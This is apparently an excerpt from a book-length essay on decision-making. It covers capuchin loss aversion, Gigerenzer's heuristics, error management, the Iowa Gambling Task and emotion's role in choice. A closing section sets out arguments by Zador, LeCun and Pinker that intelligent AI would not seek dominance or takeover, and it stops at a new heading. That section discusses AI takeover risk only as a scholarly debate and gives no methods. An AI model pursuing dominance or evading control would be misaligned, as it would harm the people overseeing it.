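Loss aversion and framing effects would tell us little about evolution if people acquired them through schooling or using money. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) looked for them in capuchin monkeys, whose ancestors separated from ours about 35 million years ago. They taught the monkeys to exchange tokens for food and let them choose between two human traders. One trader showed a monkey one piece of apple and added a second piece half the time. The other showed two pieces and took one away half the time. Both gave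 one and a half pieces on average, but the monkeys preferred the trader who sometimes added a piece. *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, a later paper from the same group, compares this preference with the way people judge outcomes against an arbitrary starting point.

In another test, one trader showed one piece and gave one, while the other showed two but always gave only one. The monkeys preferred the first trader, which suggested that they were avoiding losses as well as seeking bonuses.

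Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008), in *On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys*, offered a simpler explanation. Removing a piece of apple takes time, so the monkeys waited longer for food from the trader who did it, and animals generally prefer to eat sooner. The results of their three experiments with monkeys and humans fitted this explanation. The trading experiments are therefore weak evidence for an inherited aversion to losses, but they show that a preference can look like a human bias and have a different cause.

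### Stanovich's argument about genes

Even if evolution produced a shortcut, it may not be good for the person who uses it. The psychologist Keith Stanovich makes this argument in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He accepts that many shortcuts helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but he thinks a rational person should judge a shortcut by her own goals. When those goals conflict with what benefited the genes, she should, in his view, use deliberate reasoning to override the shortcut.

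The conflict can arise even in the conditions in which the shortcut evolved. Stanovich draws on the work of William Cooper, who argued in 1989 that selection can favour choices that are bad for the individual making them. Imagine birds that can nest in a valley or on a hill. Valley nests survive only in dry years, which are 70% of all years, and hill nests survive only in wet ones. A bird that cares about its own brood should always nest in the valley. But if every bird of one genetic type did so, the first wet year would wipe out the whole generation. If a fraction $q$ of them nest in the valley, the type's long-run growth rate is proportional to

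$$q^{0.7}(1-q)^{0.3}$$

which is zero at $q=1$ and highest at $q=0.7$. Selection would therefore favour birds that choose the hill 30% of the time, although each bird that does so cuts its own chance of success from 70% to 30%.

If a lamp shows red 70% of the time and green 30%, in random order, someone who always guesses red will be right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess red about 70% of the time, which makes them right on only 58% of trials ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that students with higher scores on tests of mental ability were more likely to guess red every time. They took this as a sign that reflection can correct an automatic response.

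People who guess in the 70–30 way may be sensibly looking for order in a sequence that happens to have none. The psychologists Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler reported in 2008 that these people were more likely to notice a pattern when the experimenters introduced one. Nobody has shown that human guessing evolved for the reason Cooper gave, so the example of the birds shows only that selection could favour a shortcut that harms the individual. Even so, that possibility means a shortcut need not be rational just because it evolved.

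### Ecological rationality

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has been the leading critic of the view that shortcuts are a source of error. His central idea, ecological rationality, is that a heuristic is rational to the extent that it suits the setting where someone uses it. He took this from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people look for a good enough option because finding the best one usually takes more time and knowledge than anyone has.

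*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives the example of a baseball player catching a high ball. He looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays the same. This takes him to where the ball comes down, so he doesn't have to calculate the landing point from the wind and the ball's speed, angle and spin. Dogs use the same method to catch frisbees, and dragonflies use it to catch prey.

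The same researchers studied a rule called take-the-best for deciding which of two things is larger, riskier or more expensive. Someone who wants to know which of two cities has more people starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. If only one city has a team, she picks that city and ignores the remaining clues. If both or neither do, she moves on to the next most reliable clue.

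Gigerenzer and his colleagues expected take-the-best to be a little less accurate than multiple regression, a statistical method that weights every clue to best fit the known cases. They compared the two on 20 sets of real data, including the dropout rates of Chicago schools. Regression did better on the cases used to set its weights, but take-the-best did better on new cases, even though it used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7.

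### How a crude rule can win

A rule's prediction can be wrong for three reasons, and statisticians have shown that its expected squared error is their sum:

$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

Bias has a narrower meaning here than in Kahneman and Tversky's work. It is the gap between the truth and the rule's average prediction across all the samples of data that someone might see. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. Noise is the unpredictable part of outcomes, which no rule can remove.

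Suppose a woman moves to a new town and wants to predict how late her bus will be. Buses there are 12 minutes late on average. Though she doesn't know it, buses on her route average only 10 minutes late, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 6 minutes. She could always predict the town average of 12. This prediction has a bias of 2 minutes and no variance, so its expected squared error is $2^2+0+6^2=40$. Or she could predict the average of her own trips so far, which has no bias but has a variance of 36 divided by the number of trips.

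| Trips so far | Error of the town average | Error of her own average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 + 0 + 36 = 40 | 0 + 12 + 36 = 48 |
| 9 | 4 + 0 + 36 = 40 | 0 + 4 + 36 = 40 |
| 36 | 4 + 0 + 36 = 40 | 0 + 1 + 36 = 37 |

After only three trips, she does better to use the town average than her own, even though the town average is wrong for her route, because one very late bus can distort an average of three trips. After more than nine trips, her own average is the better guide.

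Gigerenzer and Brighton found the same pattern when they fitted curves to London's daily temperatures for 2000. More flexible curves matched the 30 days in the sample better. But a fairly simple curve best predicted days outside the sample, and very flexible ones did badly because they had fitted chance variation in the weather.

This explains how ignoring information can help, but it doesn't show that ignoring it is the best policy. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* argues that it rarely is, because giving limited data some weight will usually work better than giving it no weight or full weight. If the bus passenger gives her three trips a weight of 25% and the town average 75%, her expected squared error falls to 39, which is lower than with either rule alone.

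However, 25% is the best weight only because of how far her route differs from the town average, which a newcomer doesn't know. If she gave her own trips a weight of 50%, the error would go back up to 40, and any higher weight would be worse than ignoring them. The argument against heuristics is correct about the ideal method, but people often lack the knowledge to use it.

### Forecasting flu

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. Its engineers began with 50 million search queries and selected 45 variables. The system missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, so the engineers increased the number of variables to about 160. It then overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

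In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a simple rule, which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu-like illness will equal the most recent official figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. They also cite a review of 97 earlier comparisons in which complex forecasting models had 27% more error on average than simple ones.

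The simple rule had an advantage because it started from an official count of last week's flu visits, while Google's system had to infer the number from searches. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested a regression that adjusted the same official figure, and it was about as accurate as the simple rule. With the official figures as first published, before corrections, the average error was 0.24 points for the regression, 0.27 for the simple rule and 0.42 for Google. Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, doubts that simplicity made the forecasts accurate and suggests that the ability to adapt quickly may matter more. The comparison supports her, but it also shows that a huge dataset can be less useful than one recent and relevant number, which is still a point in favour of people who rely on what happened last.

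### Cheap mistakes and costly ones

Some shortcuts may work better because they make more mistakes than necessary. Haselton and Nettle explain many of these with error management theory in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). If one kind of mistake has regularly done more harm than its opposite, selection should favour minds that make the less harmful mistake more often.

Suppose a walker hears a rustle that has a probability $p$ of being a snake. If she jumps back and there is no snake, she pays the cost of a false alarm, $C_{fa}$. If she walks on and there is one, she pays the cost of a miss, $C_{miss}$. Jumping back costs her $(1-p)\,C_{fa}$ on average and walking on costs $p\,C_{miss}$, so she should jump when

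$$p>\frac{C_{fa}}{C_{fa}+C_{miss}}$$

If a needless jump does her 1 unit of harm and ignoring a snake does 100, she does better on average by jumping whenever the chance of a snake is above 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose she hears 1,000 rustles and 20 of them are snakes. Jumping every time does her 980 units of harm through false alarms, while ignoring every rustle does 2,000. She would be better off jumping every time, even though nearly all of her jumps would be mistakes.

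Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same reasoning to anxiety, pain, coughing and vomiting. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn toast because they want one that never misses a fire. He adds that better information would allow fewer false alarms without loss of safety. Simulations in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* fit this point. Lone individuals and small cooperative groups evolved a bias towards the less harmful mistake, but large groups did not, because their members shared enough information to be accurate without it.

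The usual objection is that this justifies cautious action but not false belief. The walker can jump back while correctly believing that there is only a 2% chance of a snake. In Haselton and Nettle's model, she is no different from someone convinced of having seen a snake, because they define believing something as behaving or reasoning as if it were true.

The difference matters when she uses the same belief for another decision. A 2% chance of a snake is a good reason to jump but a poor reason to wake the village or burn the field. If she keeps an accurate probability in mind, she can weigh it against the consequences of each action. If she simply believes there is a snake, she will overreact whenever a false alarm would do serious harm. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) supports the objection with a model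 and an experiment. When one mistake was worse than the other, people's choices shifted towards the less serious one. But in the model, beliefs often still evolved in the right direction unless the bias was strong.

Haselton and Nettle, however, describe experiments by the psychologist John Neuhoff in which listeners heard sounds from loudspeakers that moved along cables. Sounds that were getting louder seemed closer than fading sounds at the same distance, and seemed to move faster. The listeners were reporting what they heard and had nothing to dodge, so the distortion was in their judgement as well as their behaviour. A false impression may be useful when something is approaching and there is no time to weigh the consequences, but this is a much weaker defence of false beliefs that people hold for years and act on in many situations.

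### Which standard, and which surroundings

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Haselton and Nettle describe the mind as designed for fitness rather than truth. Stanovich could accept this and still say that a person has no duty to serve her genes. His argument has less force against Gigerenzer, who usually tests whether a rule accurately answers questions that people want answered.

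Gigerenzer objects to using consistency as a general test of rationality. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* contrasts two ways to justify a standard of rationality. One is to start from ideal principles and check whether people follow them, and the other is to work out how creatures with human abilities could reach their goals in the world they live in. On the first approach, the students in the disease experiment made an error because their choices changed with the wording. On the second, someone would have to show that such choices leave people worse off. The pair of bets that was $10 worse whatever happened shows such a loss, but the disease problem by itself doesn't.

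The other source of disagreement is mismatch, the harm that results when an evolved response meets conditions unlike those that shaped it. Johnson (2013) points out that animals with plenty of food should avoid risks, while selection can favour risk-taking in animals in danger of starving. A bird that needs 10 seeds to survive the night should pass up a sure 8 for an even chance of 12 or 4, but it should take a sure 12 over an even chance of 16 or 8. The bird is cautious above a threshold and takes risks below it, much like the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. But the bird's threshold is the amount of food it needs to survive, while the threshold in the disease problem depends on how the question is worded.

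Gigerenzer defends human reasoning with a similar idea, that our ancestors met events one at a time and could count them, but never saw a percentage. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Most people can't work out how likely someone who tests positive is to be ill. They find it easier with counts. Out of 100 people, 10 are ill and 9 of those test positive, as do 9 of the 90 healthy people, so the chance is 9 in 18, or one half. In one study, 21% of 160 gynaecologists solved a problem of this kind about breast cancer, and 87% did after learning to turn percentages into counts.

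So this error is easier to correct than the comparison with visual illusions suggests. But it was still an error, and the doctors who made it had the information as percentages and had patients who depended on them.

Mismatch can also make a shortcut's effects cruel. Haselton and Nettle report that students who had read about a local hepatitis outbreak linked disability with disease more strongly than other students did. Avoiding anyone who looked unusual may once have been an easy way to avoid infection, but today it mostly harms people who are not infectious.

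Other shortcuts still work as well as they ever did. The fielder's trick is one, because balls still fall the same way. Judging danger by remembered examples worked better when most examples came from people's own lives and those of their neighbours. Many now come from news reports, which cover tornadoes because they are rare but leave out most deaths from diabetes, a common cause of death.

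## Emotion: what it does to decisions

Remembering a news report about a tornado often brings back some of the fear. People have long disagreed about whether such feelings help or hinder decisions. Plato compared emotion to an unruly horse that reason has to control, whereas David Hume thought reason could only serve the passions, because it can't make anyone want anything. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have studied the question in people whose brain damage has dulled their emotions.

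### Damasio's hypothesis

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a man he calls Elliot, who did well in business until he developed a brain tumour. After surgeons removed the tumour and some damaged brain tissue, Elliot still scored well on tests of intelligence and memory. He could also say what a sensible person would do in a difficult situation, but he might spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort a pile of papers. He lost his job, put his savings into a scheme with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He talked about all this calmly, as though it had happened to somebody else.

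The damage was mainly in Elliot's ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, near the midline. Damasio had seen other patients with damage there who reasoned well, felt little and made terrible decisions. He proposed that they decided badly because they felt so little, and called this the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body").

Suppose a woman lends money to a charming stranger and never sees it again. When she realises this, her stomach tightens and her heart pounds, and her brain links that state to the kind of situation that led to it. A year later, another charming stranger asks for a loan. As she imagines agreeing, a weaker version of the bad feeling, called a somatic marker, comes back, and she turns him down or at least asks more questions. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005)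 describes a bad marker as an alarm bell and a good one as an incentive. The marker can influence her without her noticing it. Damasio also thinks the brain can sometimes imitate a bodily state without producing it, so her body need not change.

A marker works much like the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, except that people acquire markers from experience.

### A card game with two bad decks

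To test the idea, Damasio's group designed a game now called the Iowa Gambling Task. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws cards from four decks. Every card wins the player some money, but some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
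| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The player knows none of this, and doesn't know that the game will end after 100 cards. Decks A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much per card. Deck B is especially tempting because its first penalty doesn't come until the ninth card.

Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage avoided a bad deck for a while after a loss, but went back to it sooner and more often.

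In a 1997 version with ten healthy people and six patients, the researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Everyone's skin conductance rose after a win or a loss. In healthy players, it also began to rise in the five seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, but this never happened in the patients. The researchers periodically stopped the game to ask players what they understood. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by around card 50 and could explain it by around card 80. But they seemed to sweat more before choosing from the bad decks, and to avoid those decks, even before they had the hunch. Some patients eventually worked out which decks were bad and still kept choosing them.

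People with damage to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, also do badly at the game. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens, 2025) reports that their skin doesn't respond even to the wins and losses. This fits Damasio's mechanism, in which a person has to feel an outcome before the feeling can come back as a warning. Amygdala damage seems to prevent the original feeling, while ventromedial damage seems to stop that feeling from coming back as a warning.

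### What the players knew

The experiment became famous for suggesting that players reacted to the bad decks before they knew anything was wrong with those decks. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players had known more than they said. The Iowa researchers had asked them only to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it, and people often leave out things they are unsure of when they answer such broad questions.

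Maia and McClelland put the original questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire after card 20 and then after every ten cards. The second group rated each deck, estimated its average result, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one. The researchers counted a student as knowing the best strategy if she favoured one of the two decks that had paid her best so far. Most students met this standard at every check, and they gave the right answer more reliably than they picked the right cards.

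Maia and McClelland accept that this doesn't prove conscious knowledge guided the choices. They also didn't test patients or measure skin conductance. But if players already know which decks are bad, they may sweat because of that knowledge.

It is also unclear what the sweating measured. In the original game, the bad decks have bigger swings as well as worse totals. When other researchers gave the bigger swings to the good decks, players sweated more before choosing from those decks but still chose them.

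Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis had never depended on players being ignorant. They claim that emotional signals help people decide, whether or not they notice the signals or know the facts. For them, the important evidence is that some patients knew which decks were bad and picked them anyway. They asked why these patients didn't sweat if knowledge caused the sweating.

Maia and McClelland (2005) replied that by card 50 at least 80% of their students knew that the $50 decks were better. The Iowa group had no statistically significant evidence of stronger skin responses to the bad decks before that point. In the patients, brain damage might have disconnected what they knew from both their sweating and their choices.

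Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients lost instead because they had trouble giving up an early favourite, as a good player must, since the $100 decks look better at first. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer had this early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. If they had been unable to learn from losses in general, they should have done badly in the rearranged game too.

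Bechara and colleagues had argued that giving up a favourite requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland pointed out that the ventromedial area connects directly to a region that helps select actions, so a stop signal wouldn't have to involve the body.

The rearranged game is strong evidence against the broad version of Damasio's hypothesis. The narrower claim that emotion helps people abandon something that used to be rewarding is still plausible. It might explain why a man stays with a bad business partner, but not why he spends an afternoon sorting papers.

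### How well healthy people play

Both sides assumed that healthy people learn to play the game well. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, counted how many cards the 40 students had taken from each deck.

| Deck | Average cards taken, original questions | Average cards taken, detailed questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | 14.4 | 14.5 |
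| B (bad) | 27.0 | 22.0 |
| C (good) | 30.7 | 31.0 |
| D (good) | 28.0 | 32.6 |

Students in one group took about 59 cards out of 100 from the good decks, and those in the other took about 64. Random choice would have given 50. They also took far more cards from B than from A, although the two decks lose the same amount. Chiu and colleagues think the students were following how often a deck paid out, since B wins on nine cards in ten.

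Half of deck C's first ten cards carry a penalty, which seems to contradict this, but each penalty only cancels the $50 win, so the player breaks even. In *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, Chiu and Lin (2007) changed the amounts so that half of deck C's cards lost money while its total stayed the same. Their 48 students then chose C about as often as A and preferred B and D, and did the same in a second game of 100 cards.

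Chiu and colleagues conclude that foresighted strategies, whether based on emotion or knowledge, probably don't exist under this kind of uncertainty. This seems to go too far, given their own figures. Decks B and D win equally often, yet the students with the detailed questionnaire took significantly more cards from D than from B. Questions about average results may have led them to think about those results, although the two groups didn't differ reliably. Even so, the healthy players were a less impressive comparison for the patients than the early reports suggested.

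Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that bodily signals help people judge risk. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* (Bossaerts, 2021) describes a study of 18 traders in London. They were better than other people at sensing their own heartbeats, and the traders who were best at it made more money and had lasted longer in the job. Bossaerts connects this to the anterior insula, a brain area that registers bodily states and also responds when risks turn out larger or smaller than expected. But the sample was small, and the study can't show that sensing a heartbeat makes anyone a better trader.

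### A game in which the patients did better

Damasio also tells of a patient with ventromedial damage who was driving on an icy road. When other drivers reached a patch of ice, they panicked, braked hard and skidded. The patient remembered that braking was a mistake, steered gently and drove on.

*Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), by Shiv, Loewenstein, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, reported an experiment with a similar result. Each player started with $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round, the player could keep a dollar or stake it on a coin flip that returned $2.50 or nothing. A staked dollar was therefore worth $1.25 on average, and a player who staked a dollar every time had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

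The 15 patients of interest had damage in areas that process emotion. Eight had damage in the orbitofrontal cortex (which overlaps the ventromedial area), four in the regions that register bodily states, and three in the amygdala. All 15 had done badly on the Iowa task.

| | Damage to emotion areas (15 people) | Healthy (19 people) | Damage elsewhere (7 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
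| Rounds invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Rounds invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

The final amounts exaggerate the advantage of the patients with damage to emotion areas. Someone who invests in a fraction $f$ of the rounds can expect to finish with $20+5f$ dollars, which gives about $24.20 for these patients, $22.90 for the healthy people and $23.00 for the other patients. The first group was lucky with the coin and the last was unlucky. By investing more often, the first group could expect to earn about $1.30 more than the healthy people, less than half of the actual $2.90 gap.

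All three groups invested often in the first few rounds, and the healthy people became more cautious as the game went on. *The dark side of emotion in decision-making* (Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara, 2005) argues that the healthy people therefore hadn't miscalculated the odds, because a miscalculation would have made them cautious from the start. The study also tested 32 people in treatment for addiction, who invested in 80.9% of rounds. Its figures for healthy people are identical to those in the other paper, and its figures for brain-damaged patients are almost identical. The two papers therefore seem to describe largely the same people, and the second is not an independent replication.

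Healthy people sometimes invest more often than those 19 did. In *Taking gambles at face value* (Winkielman, Trujillo and colleagues, 2022), 44 students given play money in a similar game invested in 74% of rounds. Before each decision, the students saw a face and said whether it was a man's or a woman's. They invested less often after an angry face than after a neutral or happy one, although the faces appeared at random and had nothing to do with the bet.

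### Why similar damage hurts in one game and helps in the other

A loss is evidence about a deck of cards but not about a fair coin. Suppose a player thinks that a new deck is equally likely to be like A or like C. Counting each card's win and penalty together, five cards in ten lose money in deck A, but only about 1.25 in ten do in deck C over the first 40 cards. If her first card loses money, the probability that the deck is like A rises from one half to

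$$\frac{0.5\cdot 0.5}{0.5\cdot 0.5+0.5\cdot 0.125}=0.8$$

Deck A loses $25 per card on average and deck C gains $25. Before the loss, she could expect to break even on each card. After it, she should expect to lose $15 on the next one, since $0.8\cdot(-25)+0.2\cdot 25=-15$. A bad feeling that puts her off the deck will probably save her money.

If she loses a coin flip, her chance of winning the next one is still one half, and each dollar she invests still returns $1.25 on average. The same bad feeling now costs her an average of 25 cents each time it stops her from investing.

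The patients may not have judged the coin any better than healthy people did. They invested at almost the same rate after wins and after losses, so they may have paid little attention to the results. If a winning flip had returned $1.50, each dollar invested would have returned only 75 cents on average, and a player who kept investing regardless would have expected to lose money. Shiv and colleagues didn't test a losing bet like this.

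A lingering bad feeling about a loss also doesn't easily explain why healthy people invested less often than the patients even after a win. Shiv and colleagues note that the odds were known for the coin but not for the decks, and they leave open whether the brain handles the two kinds of decision differently.

Ventromedial damage doesn't seem to make people's preferences circular, although earlier studies had suggested that it did. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) asked patients to choose repeatedly between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar, and between gambles. The patients changed their minds more often than other people, but their choices still fitted a consistent ranking with some random variation. Someone with this damage can therefore pass a test of consistency and still make financial decisions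 that bankrupt them.

### Two studies of amygdala damage

A 2010 study by Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs reported reduced loss aversion in two patients with amygdala damage. They offered people bets such as an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15, which most people turn down. According to Caltech, where Camerer and Adolphs worked, both patients took risky bets much more often than people of the same age and education, and showed no aversion to losing money. The patients still responded normally to changes in how good or how risky a bet was.

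In the same year, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues tested whether such damage also removes the effect of wording, in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion* (2010). They studied 34-year-old twin sisters with a rare inherited disease that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain. In a typical round, a player received €50 and could either gamble or take a sure amount, which the researchers described as keeping €10 or as losing €40. Twenty healthy women gambled about 23 percentage points more often when the sure amount was described as a loss. The difference was 15 points for one twin and 18 for the other, well within the normal range.

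Talmi and colleagues were surprised because brain scans had linked the amygdala to framing. They suggest that the amygdala may be active during such choices without causing them, or that other parts of the twins' brains had taken over its function since childhood. But the patients who showed no loss aversion had the same disease, so the second explanation doesn't easily account for the difference between the two studies.

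The results may not conflict. Tversky and Kahneman treated framing and loss aversion as separate effects, and if they were right, a person could lose one and keep the other. The twins also gambled more than an estimated nine in ten healthy people would, which fits the first study, although with only two patients the difference wasn't statistically significant. The first study also had only two patients, so neither study can establish what the amygdala does in everyone else.

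### Unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones. Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned players' brains and found that unfair offers increased activity in the anterior insula, especially when the player went on to reject them. They took this as a sign that emotion plays an important part in the decision.

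*Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Koenigs and Tranel, 2007) reports that patients with this damage, given 22 offers to split $10, rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did. If the damage simply reduced emotion, the patients should have accepted more of these offers. Koenigs and Tranel think the ventromedial area normally helps people control their emotions, so damage to it leaves anger unchecked.

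Another finding is hard to reconcile with that explanation. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes an experiment in which similar patients considered whether to push a man into the path of a runaway trolley to save several other people. They were more willing than most people to approve, which suggests too little emotion rather than too much. The two tasks differ in that players in the ultimatum game could gain or lose real money, while people judging the dilemma only had to say what someone ought to do.

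The emotions involved are different too. A player who rejects $1 is probably angry, whereas someone who refuses to push the man is concerned about him or expects to feel guilty. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt* reports that six patients with ventromedial damage divided money in ways that showed less guilt than other people's choices did. Damage there may weaken guilt without weakening anger, but this is only a reasonable guess, because the patients were few and their injuries differed.

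### Anger and guilt as commitments

A player known for rejecting insulting offers would probably receive better ones, so rejecting $1 could benefit the player even though it looks irrational to give up a dollar to punish someone. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argues that anger can benefit a person in this way even when the angry act itself is a net loss.

In his example, Jones owns a $200 leather briefcase that Smith wants to steal. If Smith steals it and Jones takes him to court, Jones will get it back and Smith will go to jail for 60 days, but Jones will lose $300 in earnings. If Jones cares only about money, he will let the theft go. Smith can predict this, so he steals the briefcase. But if Smith knows that Jones would be too furious to care about the $300, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones never has to go to court.

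A calm Jones could threaten to sue, but Smith would know that Jones had no reason to carry out the threat. Anger makes the threat credible because it would make Jones sue even if suing left him worse off.

A quick temper only helps Jones if it deters enough thieves. If he is calm, he loses $200 each time someone wants his briefcase. If he is prone to anger, he loses nothing when his temper deters the thief and $300 when it doesn't, so he comes out ahead if it deters more than one thief in three. His temper will not deter a stranger who knows nothing about him.

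Guilt can make promises credible in a similar way. Suppose two people could run a profitable restaurant together, but the cook could take bribes from suppliers and the manager could steal from the till without anyone finding out. If each knows the other would feel too guilty to cheat, they can trust each other and share the profits. Two people without guilt would have to turn the opportunity down, even if both preferred an honest partnership to none. As with anger, guilt brings this benefit only if other people can recognise it beforehand.

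Frank thinks they often can, because people blush without meaning to and few can control all the muscles of the face. He tested the idea with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in an experiment published in 1993. Strangers talked in small groups for half an hour, then each privately chose whether to cooperate with or cheat the others in a game for money. About a quarter of the decisions were to cheat, but when a player predicted that a partner would cheat, the partner did so more than half the time.

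One objection is that people can fake these displays. Someone who looked honest but felt no guilt would gain other people's trust and keep whatever he made by cheating them. Natural selection should favour him over someone who feels guilt, until an honest face no longer indicates honesty. Successful con artists show that some people can already fake honesty.

Frank accepts that there will always be some cheats. When nearly everyone is honest, few people bother to look closely at a new partner, so cheats do well and become more common. People then take more care, and cheats do worse. The population ends up as a mixture of honest people and cheats. This reply requires only that fake displays be harder to produce than sincere ones, and the 1993 experiment suggests that people can tell the difference some of the time. It also suggests that they make many mistakes, since a large share of the partners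 whom players suspected in fact cooperated.

### What to pay attention to

Fear of a bad deck and anger at a thief affect how people respond to something they are already thinking about. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argues in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotion also determines what people think about in the first place.

A father on a crowded beach could notice the number of umbrellas, the price of ice cream, the colour of the towels, or how far his small son is from the water. He can use logic to work out what follows from any of these facts, but not to decide which of them to consider. If he checked whether each one mattered, he would never finish. Philosophers call this the frame problem. De Sousa argues that emotions address it by making a few things stand out, and by influencing which questions people ask about them and which conclusions they draw. The father loves his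 son and worries about him, so he watches the distance to the water and ignores the towels.

Shiv and colleagues write that emotions speed up decisions by narrowing the options. The patient who drove so well on the ice shows what can happen without this narrowing. The day after that drive, Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment. The patient spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each one, including other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, he agreed at once.

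A simple rule could have ended that deliberation without any emotion. Someone using take-the-best to judge which of two cities is larger stops at the first clue that distinguishes them, and the patient could have stopped at the first date that suited him. De Sousa is right that something has to limit what people consider, but it need not always be an emotion. His argument is more persuasive about how people come to ask a question at all, because take-the-best is useful only to someone who already wants to know which city is larger.

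Emotion can also direct attention to the wrong things. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago has almost no evidence that Othello's wife is unfaithful, but he makes Othello so jealous that Othello treats a missing handkerchief as proof. In late 2001, many Americans planning a journey feared hijackers and gave too little thought to car crashes.

The card and coin games hardly test de Sousa's claim, because the researchers had already decided what the players should think about. They gave each patient four decks or one coin and told him to win as much as he could. But at the office, Elliot had to notice for himself that he had spent the whole afternoon sorting papers.

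## The view that a mind that did not evolve wants nothing of its own

Elliot had a lifetime of human wants before brain damage dulled his emotions, but a machine would start with no such history. Several scientists and philosophers conclude that it would want nothing of its own, however intelligent it became, and that people who fear an AI takeover are therefore worrying about the wrong thing.

### Intelligence and dominance

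The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue for this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal itself has to come from something else. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because cleverness helped our primate ancestors gain rank and have more children. They compare intelligence to a ram's horns, which help him win fights but don't make him want to fight.

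Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. In a public exchange about the article, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun also linked dominance to social life, saying that orangutans don't try to dominate one another because they live mostly alone.

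The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar case a few years earlier in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Engineers who build a machine to drive a car don't have to make it seek a mate or avoid rotten meat. He accused people who predict robot coups of projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and asked why so few of them imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he explained that intelligence and ambition seem inseparable because human reasoning is a product of natural selection, which is competitive, and so comes with goals such as defeating rivals and amassing resources.

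Pinker accepts that machines can have purposes. He describes purpose as control guided by the difference between how things are and a goal state, and even a thermostat has this kind of control. He denies only that intelligence would bring with it a wish to rule.

### What training selects

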